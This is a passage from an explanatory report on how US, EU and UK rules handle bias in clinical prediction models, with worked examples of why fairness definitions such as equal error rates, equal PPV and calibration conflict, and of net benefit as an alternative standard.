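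Patients can sue under Section 1557 without waiting for the government. But the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under the Title VI regulations, and lower courts have disagreed about whether that limit also applies to Section 1557. La Cava and colleagues are uncertain whether private suits will be common or effective.

### Tools that leave protected attributes out

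Whether a hospital has a duty to identify a tool depends on the tool's input variables. La Cava and colleagues argue that this directs hospitals to the wrong tools, because a model can discriminate through variables that merely correlate with a protected attribute. Lawyers call this *proxy discrimination*. The standard example is redlining, in which American lenders and other financial firms refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods. The firms decided by address, which was useful to them because it stood in for race.

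A machine-learning model can do the same thing without anyone intending it, because training rewards any correlation that improves the predictions. La Cava and colleagues' examples include the cost-predicting algorithm, which left out race, and chest X-ray models that performed worse for underserved patients even though the models used no protected attributes. They note that HHS acknowledged the problem and chose to handle it case by case. The general ban still applies to such tools, but hospitals have no duty to look for them.

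This gap is narrower than the critique implies, at least for clinical prediction models. Age and sex are protected attributes too, and most of these models use at least one of them. Even the cost-predicting algorithm used both, so a hospital using it today would have to identify it. Once a hospital identifies a tool, its duty to reduce risk covers discrimination from the tool's use generally, not only discrimination by the attribute that triggered the identification. But a hospital that identifies a model because it uses age may check only how the model treats older patients, and the rule gives it little reason to check further.

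La Cava and colleagues also worry that the rule will push developers to drop useful variables. They simulate two groups of equal size with the same distribution of a clinical risk factor, in which 20% of one group and 50% of the other have the outcome. A model that uses only the risk factor will predict an average risk of 35% for both groups, which is 15 points too high for the first and 15 points too low for the second. Adding group membership fixes this, but it also subjects the model to a continuing duty of review that does not apply to the less accurate model.

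The arithmetic is right, and a hospital short of staff might well prefer the tool that needs no review. La Cava and colleagues don't give an example of a developer that dropped a variable because of the rule, so the size of the effect is unknown. Including the variable isn't always the fairer choice, and La Cava and colleagues accept that a rule aimed at inputs catches some real problems, such as the kidney function equations that adjusted for race.

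La Cava and colleagues' third complaint is that the Office for Civil Rights underestimated the burden of the rule. The office assumed that an organisation could review all its decision-support tools for discrimination in one hour. La Cava and colleagues compare this with the review of a two-variable kidney function equation, which took ten months, and conclude that the estimate is probably off by orders of magnitude. The comparison is extreme, because that review was done by a national task force rethinking the use of race across a whole specialty. But an hour would barely be enough to list the tools in a large hospital, let alone test them.

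The rule does not specify which measure to compare between groups or how large a difference amounts to discrimination. When an outcome is more common in one group than another, a developer usually cannot equalise both PPV and error rates, so almost any design leaves a gap that someone could call unlawful. La Cava and colleagues want HHS or a similar body to publish a standard implementation guide, with lighter expectations for small hospitals and possibly a "safe harbour" that protects those who follow it. They would also choose which tools to audit by the outcome predicted, starting with conditions in which researchers have already documented large disparities. This is better than choosing by inputs, although people would first have to agree on the list of disparities.

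### Thirty-one facts about each tool

A hospital that wants to reduce the risk from a purchased model needs information from the vendor. A second federal rule guarantees the hospital some of that information until 28 December 2026.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal office known for a time as ASTP, certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified records to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the main vendors seek it. A 2024 rule known as HTI-1 added a requirement for vendors that supply predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts and readmission scores, with their software. Since January 2025, they have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each tool, a list often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the attributes' main subjects: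 who built and paid for the tool, who it is for, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it.

Several attributes concern fairness. The regulation, set out in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), requires the vendor to disclose whether the tool uses characteristics such as race or sex, how representative the training data were, and what the developer did to make the output fair. It also requires measures of fairness in test data. For the same measures in data from elsewhere or from the hospital itself, the vendor may state that it has no information.

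This was the closest American law came to requiring a fairness result for each model. It still fell far short of an audit, because the vendor did the testing, chose the fairness measure, and could sell the tool even after a bad result.

### Why the government removed the disclosure rule

In December 2025 the office proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final version, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14, revises seven and keeps 39 intact, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. But like the proposal, it ends the model card requirement and the vendor's duty to manage its tools' risks. That duty included watching for a decline in performance, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

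In the proposed rule, ASTP/ONC gave several reasons for removing the duties. President Trump had revoked the executive orders on AI and racial equity that the office had cited when it adopted them, and a new order told agencies to remove barriers to AI. The office's more practical arguments were these:

- Vendors reported that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to use the information. The office knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute.
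- The office had predicted that better-informed hospitals would choose better models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone. It had found no evidence that this was happening.
- The duties applied to makers of certified records but not to other companies selling similar AI, and the office had no power to extend them.
- Vendors considered the duties a burden that slowed innovation.

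According to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule also describes the safety of algorithms as a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

The third argument is strong, because a hospital could get a model card for a sepsis score from its record vendor but nothing for a competing score from a start-up. The second is weak, because vendors had only begun deploying the cards in early 2025, and less than a year is too short to see an effect on which models hospitals buy. The evidence for the first came from the vendors' own trade association, the EHR Association (2026), which was pleased that the final rule adopted several of its recommendations.

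Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the model card. Healthcare Dive reports that John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, called the requirements the only enforceable standard of transparency for AI in doctors' daily work. The American Hospital Association (2026), which speaks for nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, warned that its members would know less about how tools were designed and tested. Both groups supported reducing paperwork in general, which makes their objection to this cut more persuasive.

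The most detailed objection came from the California Department of Justice (2026), which had been investigating bias in hospital algorithms since August 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased and could not see how the vendor had built it. Some had removed race from their data but reported no check on whether this reduced or increased bias. The department concluded that ONC should improve, rather than abolish, model cards that clinicians find hard to use.

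It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency in AI as important. The survey is weak evidence against the government's complaint, because the respondents were members of a group that promotes model cards, and rating transparency as important doesn't show that they use the information.

A better answer is that the government was counting the wrong readers. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for the committees that choose, buy and oversee a hospital's software. A committee deciding whether to install a sepsis model has a reason to read about its training data that a nurse responding to an alert does not. Nobody appears to have measured how often these committees used the cards, so there is little evidence that the cards were either useless or essential.

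The two federal rules also worked together, since HHS considers the developer's disclosures, among other things, when judging whether a hospital made reasonable efforts under 92.210. Once HTI-5 takes effect, the hospital will still have its legal duty but will no longer be guaranteed that information. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and request them again at every update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may not have the bargaining power.

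### Which models the FDA reviews

ONC's argument that algorithm safety belongs to the FDA holds only for software the FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from device law if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as a patient's records, and must advise health professionals rather than patients. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

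Most of the argument about prediction models concerns the last condition, that a clinician can check the software's reasoning. A clinician can check a short equation based on blood pressure and cholesterol, but not a model with hundreds of inputs. In 2022 the FDA advised that software giving a risk score for a specific disease would generally count as a device. It relaxed this guidance in January 2026 but still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, because the clinician has no time to check the reasoning. A ten-year heart risk calculator is therefore more likely to be exempt from FDA review than a sepsis alert.

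The FDA still only recommends testing across groups, even for software that is a medical device. In draft guidance from January 2025, it advises makers of AI devices to use data representative of the intended patients and to report performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. Reviewers may question a maker that ignores this advice. In August 2026 the agency asked for views on generative AI (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*), but most clinical prediction models are not generative because they only estimate a probability.

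### State laws

States have filled little of the gap, and they differ on disparate impact. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but says that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. It also requires health providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A Texas hospital could therefore use a model with a large racial disparity and still comply with this law, if nobody intended the disparity and the hospital told patients about the AI.

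New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules in December 2025 that recognise disparate-impact claims under state law, including claims about automated tools. The rules apply to places open to the public, such as hospitals. They do not require audits, though an audit would be useful evidence for either side in such a case.

California's attorney general says a biased algorithm may violate existing civil rights law. Since January 2025, the state has also required health insurers to apply AI fairly and equitably when they use it to judge whether treatment is necessary. This requirement covers payment decisions, so it does not apply to a hospital's sepsis or readmission model.

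### The European Union's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, to approve it before sale. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs this approval, so the Act should cover most machine-learning prediction models sold in Europe. It is less clear whether the Act covers traditional regression equations, because its definition of AI may exclude some simple statistical methods.

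Article 10 requires the maker to train and test the system on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people it is for. The maker must also examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under other provisions, the maker's technical file must give the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom it is meant to be used, and the instructions for users must include performance for such groups where appropriate.

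Hospitals have lighter duties. They must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and make sure any input data they control are suitable. The Act requires some public services to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, but not when the system is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

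None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start in August 2027, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to August 2028. They will generally cover a model already on sale by that date only if the maker later changes its design significantly. Many hospitals could therefore still be using models in the mid-2030s that nobody has tested against the Act.

The same regulation added Article 4a, which covers the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. An auditor cannot compare ethnic groups without knowing patients' ethnicity, but EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. The original Act let makers of high-risk systems use such data when they needed it for this purpose, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do. They also had to limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. Article 4a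 incorporates this exception. When the European Commission proposed the article in November 2025, it aimed to extend the exception to users such as hospitals and to systems that are not high-risk.

Article 4a removes a legal excuse for not auditing by permitting the use of sensitive data. But it doesn't require anyone to collect those data, so it will not help a hospital that has never recorded its patients' ethnicity.

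In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed a revision of the EU's medical device regulations that could undo much of this for medicine. It would move devices to a different list in the AI Act, so the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission would write AI requirements into device law later. Supporters want to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules, but the provisions on bias would then depend on legislation that nobody has drafted. The proposal is still pending, so a developer planning for 2028 does not know which rules it will have to follow.

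### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Makers of medical software must comply with device law, which requires evidence of safety and performance but has no separate fairness test. The Equality Act 2010 imposes a stronger obligation by requiring public bodies in Great Britain, including NHS hospitals, to have "due regard" to eliminating discrimination.

In 2020, the Court of Appeal applied this duty to software. It ruled against South Wales Police because the force had never tried to satisfy itself that its facial recognition program was free of racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the force. A hospital that buys a prediction model is in a similar position, so a vendor's assurance alone may not be enough. However, no court has yet applied the ruling to a clinical model, and the duty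 to have "due regard" requires proper enquiries but sets no standard for the model itself.

### Whether any of these rules mandates an audit

No law in force in the United States, the EU or the UK in December 2026 mandates fairness audits, in the strict sense, for clinical prediction models. Such a law would require someone to compare a model's performance between named groups of patients, using a stated measure, both before and after the model goes into use, and would let an authority act on the result.

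The AI Act would come closest to requiring a fairness audit if its duties reach medical devices in 2028 as planned. A notified body would see the accuracy figures for particular groups and could refuse approval, but the Act doesn't specify which measure to use or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The American civil rights rule encourages audits indirectly, by making a hospital responsible for discrimination that results from its tools even if it never measured their performance. This gives a cautious hospital a good reason to audit, but that reason depends on the threat of enforcement, which is currently weak for unintended gaps.

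## The competing definitions of fairness and why they conflict

None of these laws specifies which measure a regulator should compare between groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures, but most of the debate concerns five definitions. A model that meets one of them will often fail to meet another, for arithmetical reasons that developers cannot avoid.

### Five definitions

Let Y = 1 if a patient has the outcome and Y = 0 if not. Let F = 1 if the model flags the patient, let S be the predicted risk, and let a and b be two groups. Then P(F = 1 | Y = 1, a) is the probability that the model flags a patient from group a who has the outcome.

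- **Demographic parity:** P(F = 1 | a) = P(F = 1 | b). The model flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal opportunity:** P(F = 1 | Y = 1, a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 1, b). Sensitivity is the same in each group.
- **Equalized odds:** equal opportunity, and also P(F = 1 | Y = 0, a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, b). Sensitivity and the false positive rate are both the same in each group.
- **Equal PPV**, or predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | F = 1, a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, b). A flag is equally likely to be right in each group.
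- **Calibration within groups:** P(Y = 1 | S = s, a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, b) = s, for every predicted risk s. A predicted risk of 20% means 20% in each group.

Demographic parity protects a group's share of a service. If flagged patients get extra nursing, a group that the model flags less often gets less of it. But demographic parity doesn't account for who is ill. A cancer model with demographic parity by age would have to flag the same share of 20-year-olds as of 60-year-olds, although La Cava and colleagues note that cancer incidence rises 40-fold between those ages.

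Fairness measures that ignore the recorded outcome can have an advantage when the record is unreliable. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a measure might have exposed the cost-predicting algorithm earlier. Under plain demographic parity, the algorithm would have appeared to favour Black people, who made up 12% of the patients in the study of that algorithm and 17.7% of the automatic referrals. An auditor would have found the fault only by comparing Black and White patients who were equally ill, a variant called conditional statistical parity.

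Equal opportunity protects patients who have the condition. When a sepsis model violates it, patients with sepsis in the group with lower sensitivity wait longer for antibiotics. Equalized odds also protects patients without the condition, since a group with a higher false positive rate undergoes more unnecessary biopsies or drug courses.

Equal positive predictive value (PPV) ensures that an alert is equally likely to be correct for each group. If alerts are right 40% of the time for men and 10% of the time for women, ten women must have a follow-up test to find one case, compared with two or three men. Nurses may also learn to ignore the alerts for women, including the correct ones.

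Calibration does the same for the predicted risk itself. If women with a predicted heart risk of 4% actually have a risk of 8%, they will miss out on statins, which the American guideline recommends from 5%. If the model overstates a group's risk, people in that group get treatment they do not need. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) adds that a miscalibrated score gives its users a reason to treat people with the same score differently by group.

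Some researchers use a weaker version of calibration, in which a given score must correspond to the same actual risk in both groups but need not equal that risk. A model that predicts 20% for patients whose true risk is 40% would pass if this were so in both groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about being treated worse than another group, from non-comparative ones. A patient whose sepsis the model missed has a non-comparative complaint even if the model misses cases at the same rate in every group. Of the five definitions, only the full version of calibration requires any accuracy.

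### Why they conflict

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that the tool's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of defendants rated high-risk who did reoffend, was equal for the two groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the same data to show that equal PPV made ProPublica's finding almost inevitable, because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants had reoffended.

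The argument needs only the definitions of the measures. Take a group of N patients with prevalence p. It contains pN patients with the outcome, and the model correctly flags pN × sensitivity of them. By the definition of PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N patients without the outcome gives Chouldechova's identity:

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity

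If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that PPV and sensitivity are both 80% in two groups of 1,000 patients:

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 200 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 400 |
| False flags | 40 | 100 |
| Patients without the outcome | 800 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |

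A healthy patient in the high-prevalence group is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in the other group. A developer can bring the high-prevalence group's false alarm rate down to 5%, but only by giving up equal sensitivity or equal PPV. If sensitivity stays at 80%, the group's PPV rises to 94%. If PPV stays at 80%, the model can flag only 125 people in the group, 100 of them correctly, and misses the other 400 who are ill.

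The size of the conflict depends on how much prevalence differs between the groups. With equal PPV and sensitivity, the ratio between the false positive rates equals the ratio between the two values of p/(1 − p), where p is prevalence. If prevalence is 10% in one group and 12% in the other, a false positive rate of 5% in the first means 6.1% in the second, a difference few auditors would worry about. Better prediction also makes the conflict smaller, although, as La Cava and colleagues write, neither more data nor a separate model for each group can remove it. If PPV and sensitivity were both 95% in the table above, the false positive rates would be 1.25% and 5%. The ratio would still be four, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3.75.

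The identity allows two notable exceptions. The groups may have the same prevalence, or the model may produce no false positives, in which case PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem that doesn't depend on a threshold. The theorem concerns three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average predicted risk in each group for people who have the outcome, and the same average predicted risk in each group for people who do not. No score can satisfy all three unless the groups have the same prevalence or the score predicts perfectly, assigning a risk of 100% to everyone who has the outcome and 0% to everyone else.

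Let p be the prevalence of the outcome in a group, y the average predicted risk among the group's patients with the outcome, and x the average among those without it. In a calibrated score the predicted risks add up to the number of outcomes, so p = (1 − p)x + py, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). For example, if a calibrated model gives patients who have the disease an average risk of 60%, patients without it will have an average risk of 10% in a group with 20% prevalence and 40% in a group with 50% prevalence.

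Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' prevalence is nearly equal or the score's predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem applies to a doctor's estimates as well as a computer's. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition called spanning, which every calibrated score meets and which is compatible with equalized odds. But a score that met both spanning and equalized odds would usually be miscalibrated for at least one group, so a clinician could not take its percentages literally.

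### One threshold and different risks

Even a perfectly calibrated score produces unequal error rates when the groups' risks are distributed differently. The readmission model described earlier flags everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more. Suppose its 1,000 patients were all fairly young, and the hospital also discharges 1,000 older patients, more of whom are at high risk.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
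|---|---|---|
| Patients at 2% risk | 500 | 200 |
| Patients at 5% risk | 200 | 200 |
| Patients at 20% risk | 200 | 300 |
| Patients at 40% risk | 100 | 300 |
| Readmitted | 100 | 194 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 52% |
| PPV | 27% | 30% |

Every prediction is accurate, and staff telephone everyone at 20% risk or higher, whatever their age. But older patients who stay well are twice as likely as younger ones to get an unnecessary call, because more of them were at high risk. Younger patients who are readmitted are more likely to have been missed, because more of their readmissions happen to patients whose predicted risk was below 20%.

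A group may have a higher false positive rate because it faces a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or just because more of its members are at high risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. Checking whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to two groups requires looking at patients whose risk is close to the threshold, but error rates are averages over everyone, including the many patients far from it.

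Epic's sepsis model may be a real example. In the Boston study, it missed more cases among young patients and raised more false alarms among older ones. A single threshold would produce that pattern if older patients were generally at higher risk, but so would a model that understated young patients' risk. An auditor could not tell from the error rates which explanation is right, and would have to check whether young and old patients with the same score developed sepsis equally often.

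### The argument for equal error rates

Supporters of error-rate parity start from what happens to patients. Knowing that a model was well calibrated does not help someone who has had an unnecessary operation. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the reasoning without endorsing it over the alternatives: people with the same outcome should get comparable treatment, and the healthy members of a high-scoring group have done nothing to deserve their higher scores.

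Chouldechova quantifies this for decisions that impose a burden. If being flagged adds a fixed penalty, such as a longer sentence, the average extra penalty on innocent people in one group is that penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. The same formula applies to an invasive test. With the rates of 5% and 20% in the earlier example, 50 of every 1,000 healthy people in one group would undergo the test, compared with 200 of every 1,000 in the other. If poverty or poor access to care caused the higher prevalence, those 200 people would be tested because of a disadvantage that other members of their group suffered.

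Another argument for legally requiring equal error rates is that it would give developers a reason to collect better data on the groups their models serve worst. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a high false positive rate is not a reliable sign of bad data. When they fitted their own model to the COMPAS data, its AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White ones, even though the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They could equalise the false positive rates by deliberately making the predictions for Black defendants less accurate, until the AUC fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

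The usual way to equalise error rates is to set a different threshold for each group, but this also has a drawback. In the COMPAS data, if 25% were the best threshold for everyone, equal false positive rates would require 17% for one group and 31% for the other, so neither group would have the best threshold. In the readmission example, a threshold of 30% for older patients would lower their false positive rate to 22%, close to the younger patients' 24%. Staff would then stop calling 300 older patients at 20% risk, 60 of whom will be readmitted, while still calling younger patients with the same risk. Sensitivity for older patients would fall to 62%.

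A hospital could also equalise the error rates without changing any patient's care. If it ran the model on 1,000 more older patients, all at 2% risk, the false positive rate for older patients would fall from 52% to 24%, and their sensitivity would be 84%, compared with 80% for younger patients. The model would then roughly satisfy equalized odds. Any rule on error rates therefore has to specify which patients the hospital counts.

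### The argument for one standard of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone. If the harm from a false alarm and the harm from a missed case are each the same for every patient, this policy makes the best decision for each patient given what is known, and no one gets less care than someone at equal risk in another group. The policy may require the model to use a protected attribute such as sex. Women with a COMPAS recidivism score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a model that ignored sex overestimated women's risk.

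Corbett-Davies and Goel regard calibration as a weak guarantee, although this position is often described as a defence of it. A bank could discriminate by estimating applicants' risk from postcode alone, and its scores might still be perfectly calibrated. A clinical model can fail in the same way. If a developer gave all 1,000 younger patients in the example their group's average risk of 10%, the score would be calibrated for that group. But with a threshold of 15%, staff would call none of them, including the 100 whose risk is really 40%.

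Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration is the only statistical criterion that fairness might require. He imagines people who are each randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Room A has 12 people with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 people with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. In each room, 10 of the 20 coins land heads.

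In room A, the false positive rate is 30%, the false negative rate is 10% and the positive predictive value is 75%. In room B, the figures are 40%, 40% and 60%. The algorithm therefore violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, all except calibration, even though prevalence is the same in both rooms. Yet it doesn't use the room to make predictions, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict better. Hedden concludes that violating the other ten criteria cannot in itself be unfair.

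The example proves only that unequal error rates do not always mean unfairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reaches a similar conclusion about false positive rates. But Hertweck and three colleagues replied to Hedden that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness criteria, a reply she summarises in *People are not coins* (2023). Hedden accepts that room membership, unlike race, is not a basis of oppression and does not affect how a coin lands. He also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, though they do not constitute it. This is a large concession for auditors, because an audit is a search for evidence. A gap in sensitivity is a good reason to investigate a model, but not a good reason to ban it automatically.

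The case for a single standard also depends on a sound label, which the cost-predicting algorithm lacked. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem and accept that thresholds might reasonably differ when a decision harms some groups more than others or when places are limited.

### Choosing by clinical use

A third position is that the right definition depends on what happens to a flagged patient. La Cava and colleagues advise developers to prioritize keeping the false negative rate low in every group if missed cases do more harm than false alarms, even if PPV then differs between groups. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* (2025) calls choosing a measure a policy decision, because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening.

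This approach would favour equal opportunity for a readmission score that leads only to a phone call, since an unnecessary call does little harm. False positives matter much more for a model used to refer women for extensive ovarian surgery. Matos and colleagues consider calibration particularly important for heart risk, where a guideline sets the treatment thresholds.

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of choice on UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children aged 2 to 23 months. Children this young cannot give a urine sample on request, so doctors have to use a catheter, which is uncomfortable. UTICalc recommends a catheter when the risk is at least 2%. The original version used race (whether the child was Black) as a predictor, and the 2022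 version replaced it with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever.

Anderson and colleagues compared the versions on equal opportunity because a screening tool should miss very few cases. They found that the gap in sensitivity between Black children and others had narrowed significantly. The change also shifted the burden of catheters toward Black children. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Of 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

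The study then estimated the value of the resulting decisions, from catheter to antibiotics to possible readmission. The gap between Black children and others on this measure fell from 0.015 to 0.007, on a scale where the average was about 0.95, and the change was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions did not bring fairer outcomes, but a study of fewer than 300 children may have been too small to detect an improvement. The values were also based on what insurers or families would pay for each event, so they may reflect little of a child's pain or health. The study does show that a model can improve on the fairness measure best suited to its purpose without a clear benefit to patients.

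Choosing a fairness definition by how the model is used is the most sensible of the three positions for a hospital, but it makes a uniform rule harder to write because the same sepsis score can prompt a nurse to look at a patient in one hospital and trigger antibiotics in another. Equal opportunity is also easy to satisfy on its own, since a model that flags every patient has a sensitivity of 100% in every group.

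### Sixty-three fairness metrics

In May 2026, Matos and colleagues published a scoping review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, mapping the field rather than pooling results. They searched five databases for English-language work from 2014 to 2024, screened 820 records, followed up references, and ended with 42 papers that described 63 fairness metrics. Nearly half of the papers came from AI research rather than medicine or ethics.

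| | Metrics (of 63) |
|---|---|
| Compare performance between groups | 48 |
| Compare the model's output regardless of the outcome | 15 |
| Depend on a decision threshold | 33 |
| Developed specifically for health care | 19 |
| Measure clinical usefulness | 1 |

Matos and colleagues judge clinical validation to be inadequate across the field, but do not say how many metrics have been validated. The 19 metrics designed for health care have not necessarily been tested there. Matos and colleagues advise against several families of metrics, including most variants of AUC, partly because nobody has tested them properly in medicine. The only metric of clinical usefulness is net benefit calculated for each group, which the next section discusses.

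They also rate the metrics, labeling demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal PPV and equal calibration "use with caution" and equalized odds "inadvisable". They recommend comparing AUC between groups if the auditor also compares calibration, and they recommend conditional statistical parity and net benefit by group under certain conditions.

These ratings are expert judgements, not experimental results. The objection to equalized odds is that a single figure combining two error rates is hard to interpret, but an auditor can avoid this by reporting sensitivity and the false positive rate separately. The general objection to metrics with a threshold is that researchers often choose the threshold arbitrarily. This is a fair criticism of many studies, but it applies less to a statin guideline, where the thresholds are published and doctors act on them.

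Two of the review's other criticisms matter more for a mandatory audit. Researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics, even though some groups are very small. And a drop in AUC from 0.90 to 0.80 may have quite different consequences for patients than a drop from 0.70 to 0.60, even though the gap is the same size. A regulator therefore could not simply adopt a metric and a limit from this literature.

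### The regulator's choice

A regulator that required groups' false positive rates to be within ten percentage points of each other would forbid the model in the readmission example, although every risk it predicts is correct. The developer could comply by neglecting older patients at 20% risk or by adding healthy older patients to those the model scores. A regulator that required only calibration would approve the model, but would also approve a crude score that gave everyone their group's average risk.

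If the regulator names no measure, the developer can choose one that the model passes. This developer would report perfect calibration and PPVs of 27% and 30%, and leave out the false positive rates of 24% and 52%. Another developer, whose model understated the risk of one group, might report that its AUC was the same in both. Both reports would be true, but a hospital could not use them to compare the two models.

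A regulator could require developers to state, before testing, what will happen to patients the model flags, which fairness measure follows from that use and how large a gap between groups they will accept. Developers would also have to publish the results for the other measures. Under such a rule, a well-calibrated model would not fail merely because prevalence differs between groups, and developers could not switch measures after seeing the results. Drug companies already have to name a trial's main outcome in advance for much the same reason. But the regulator would still have to decide, for each type of model, whether a missed case or a false alarm is worse, and be willing to reject a developer's answer.

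## Clinical benefit as an alternative standard

A decision threshold contains a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Some researchers therefore want auditors to use that judgement to calculate how much a model benefits each group. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) recommends auditing a clinical model with fairness measures only if the auditor can relate them to the effects of the care that the model triggers.

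### Net benefit

Net benefit counts the patients whom a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of correct flags, FP is the number of false alarms, n is the number of patients assessed and t is the decision threshold. At a threshold of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one correct flag. A net benefit of 60 per 1,000 means that using the model is as good as correctly flagging 60 of every 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

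Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in three groups of 1,000 patients, and the threshold is 10%.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 40 | 16 |
| False alarms | 180 | 190 | 196 |
| Penalty (false alarms ÷ 9) | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 | 60 | 19 | −6 |
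| PPV | 31% | 17% | 8% |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly, but its net benefit is three times as high in the first group as in the second, and it is negative in the third. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the third group would be better off without the model.

The model harms the third group because only 8% of the patients it flags there have the outcome (PPV row), which is below the 10% risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. In general, net benefit is positive only when PPV is above the threshold. A model that is calibrated within a group always meets this condition, because everyone it flags has a risk at or above the threshold.

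A model also has to do better than flagging everyone. In a group with a prevalence of 30%, flagging everyone at this threshold has a net benefit of 222 per 1,000, so a model with a net benefit of 200 per 1,000 would be worse than flagging everyone.

### Whether unequal benefit is unfair

Much of the threefold gap between the first two groups reflects a difference in need. A perfect model would have a net benefit of 100 per 1,000 in the first group and 50 in the second, because the first has twice as many patients to find. The rest of the gap arises because the second, healthier group has more false alarms and fewer correct flags to offset them. The model therefore delivers 60% of the possible benefit in the first group and 38% in the second.

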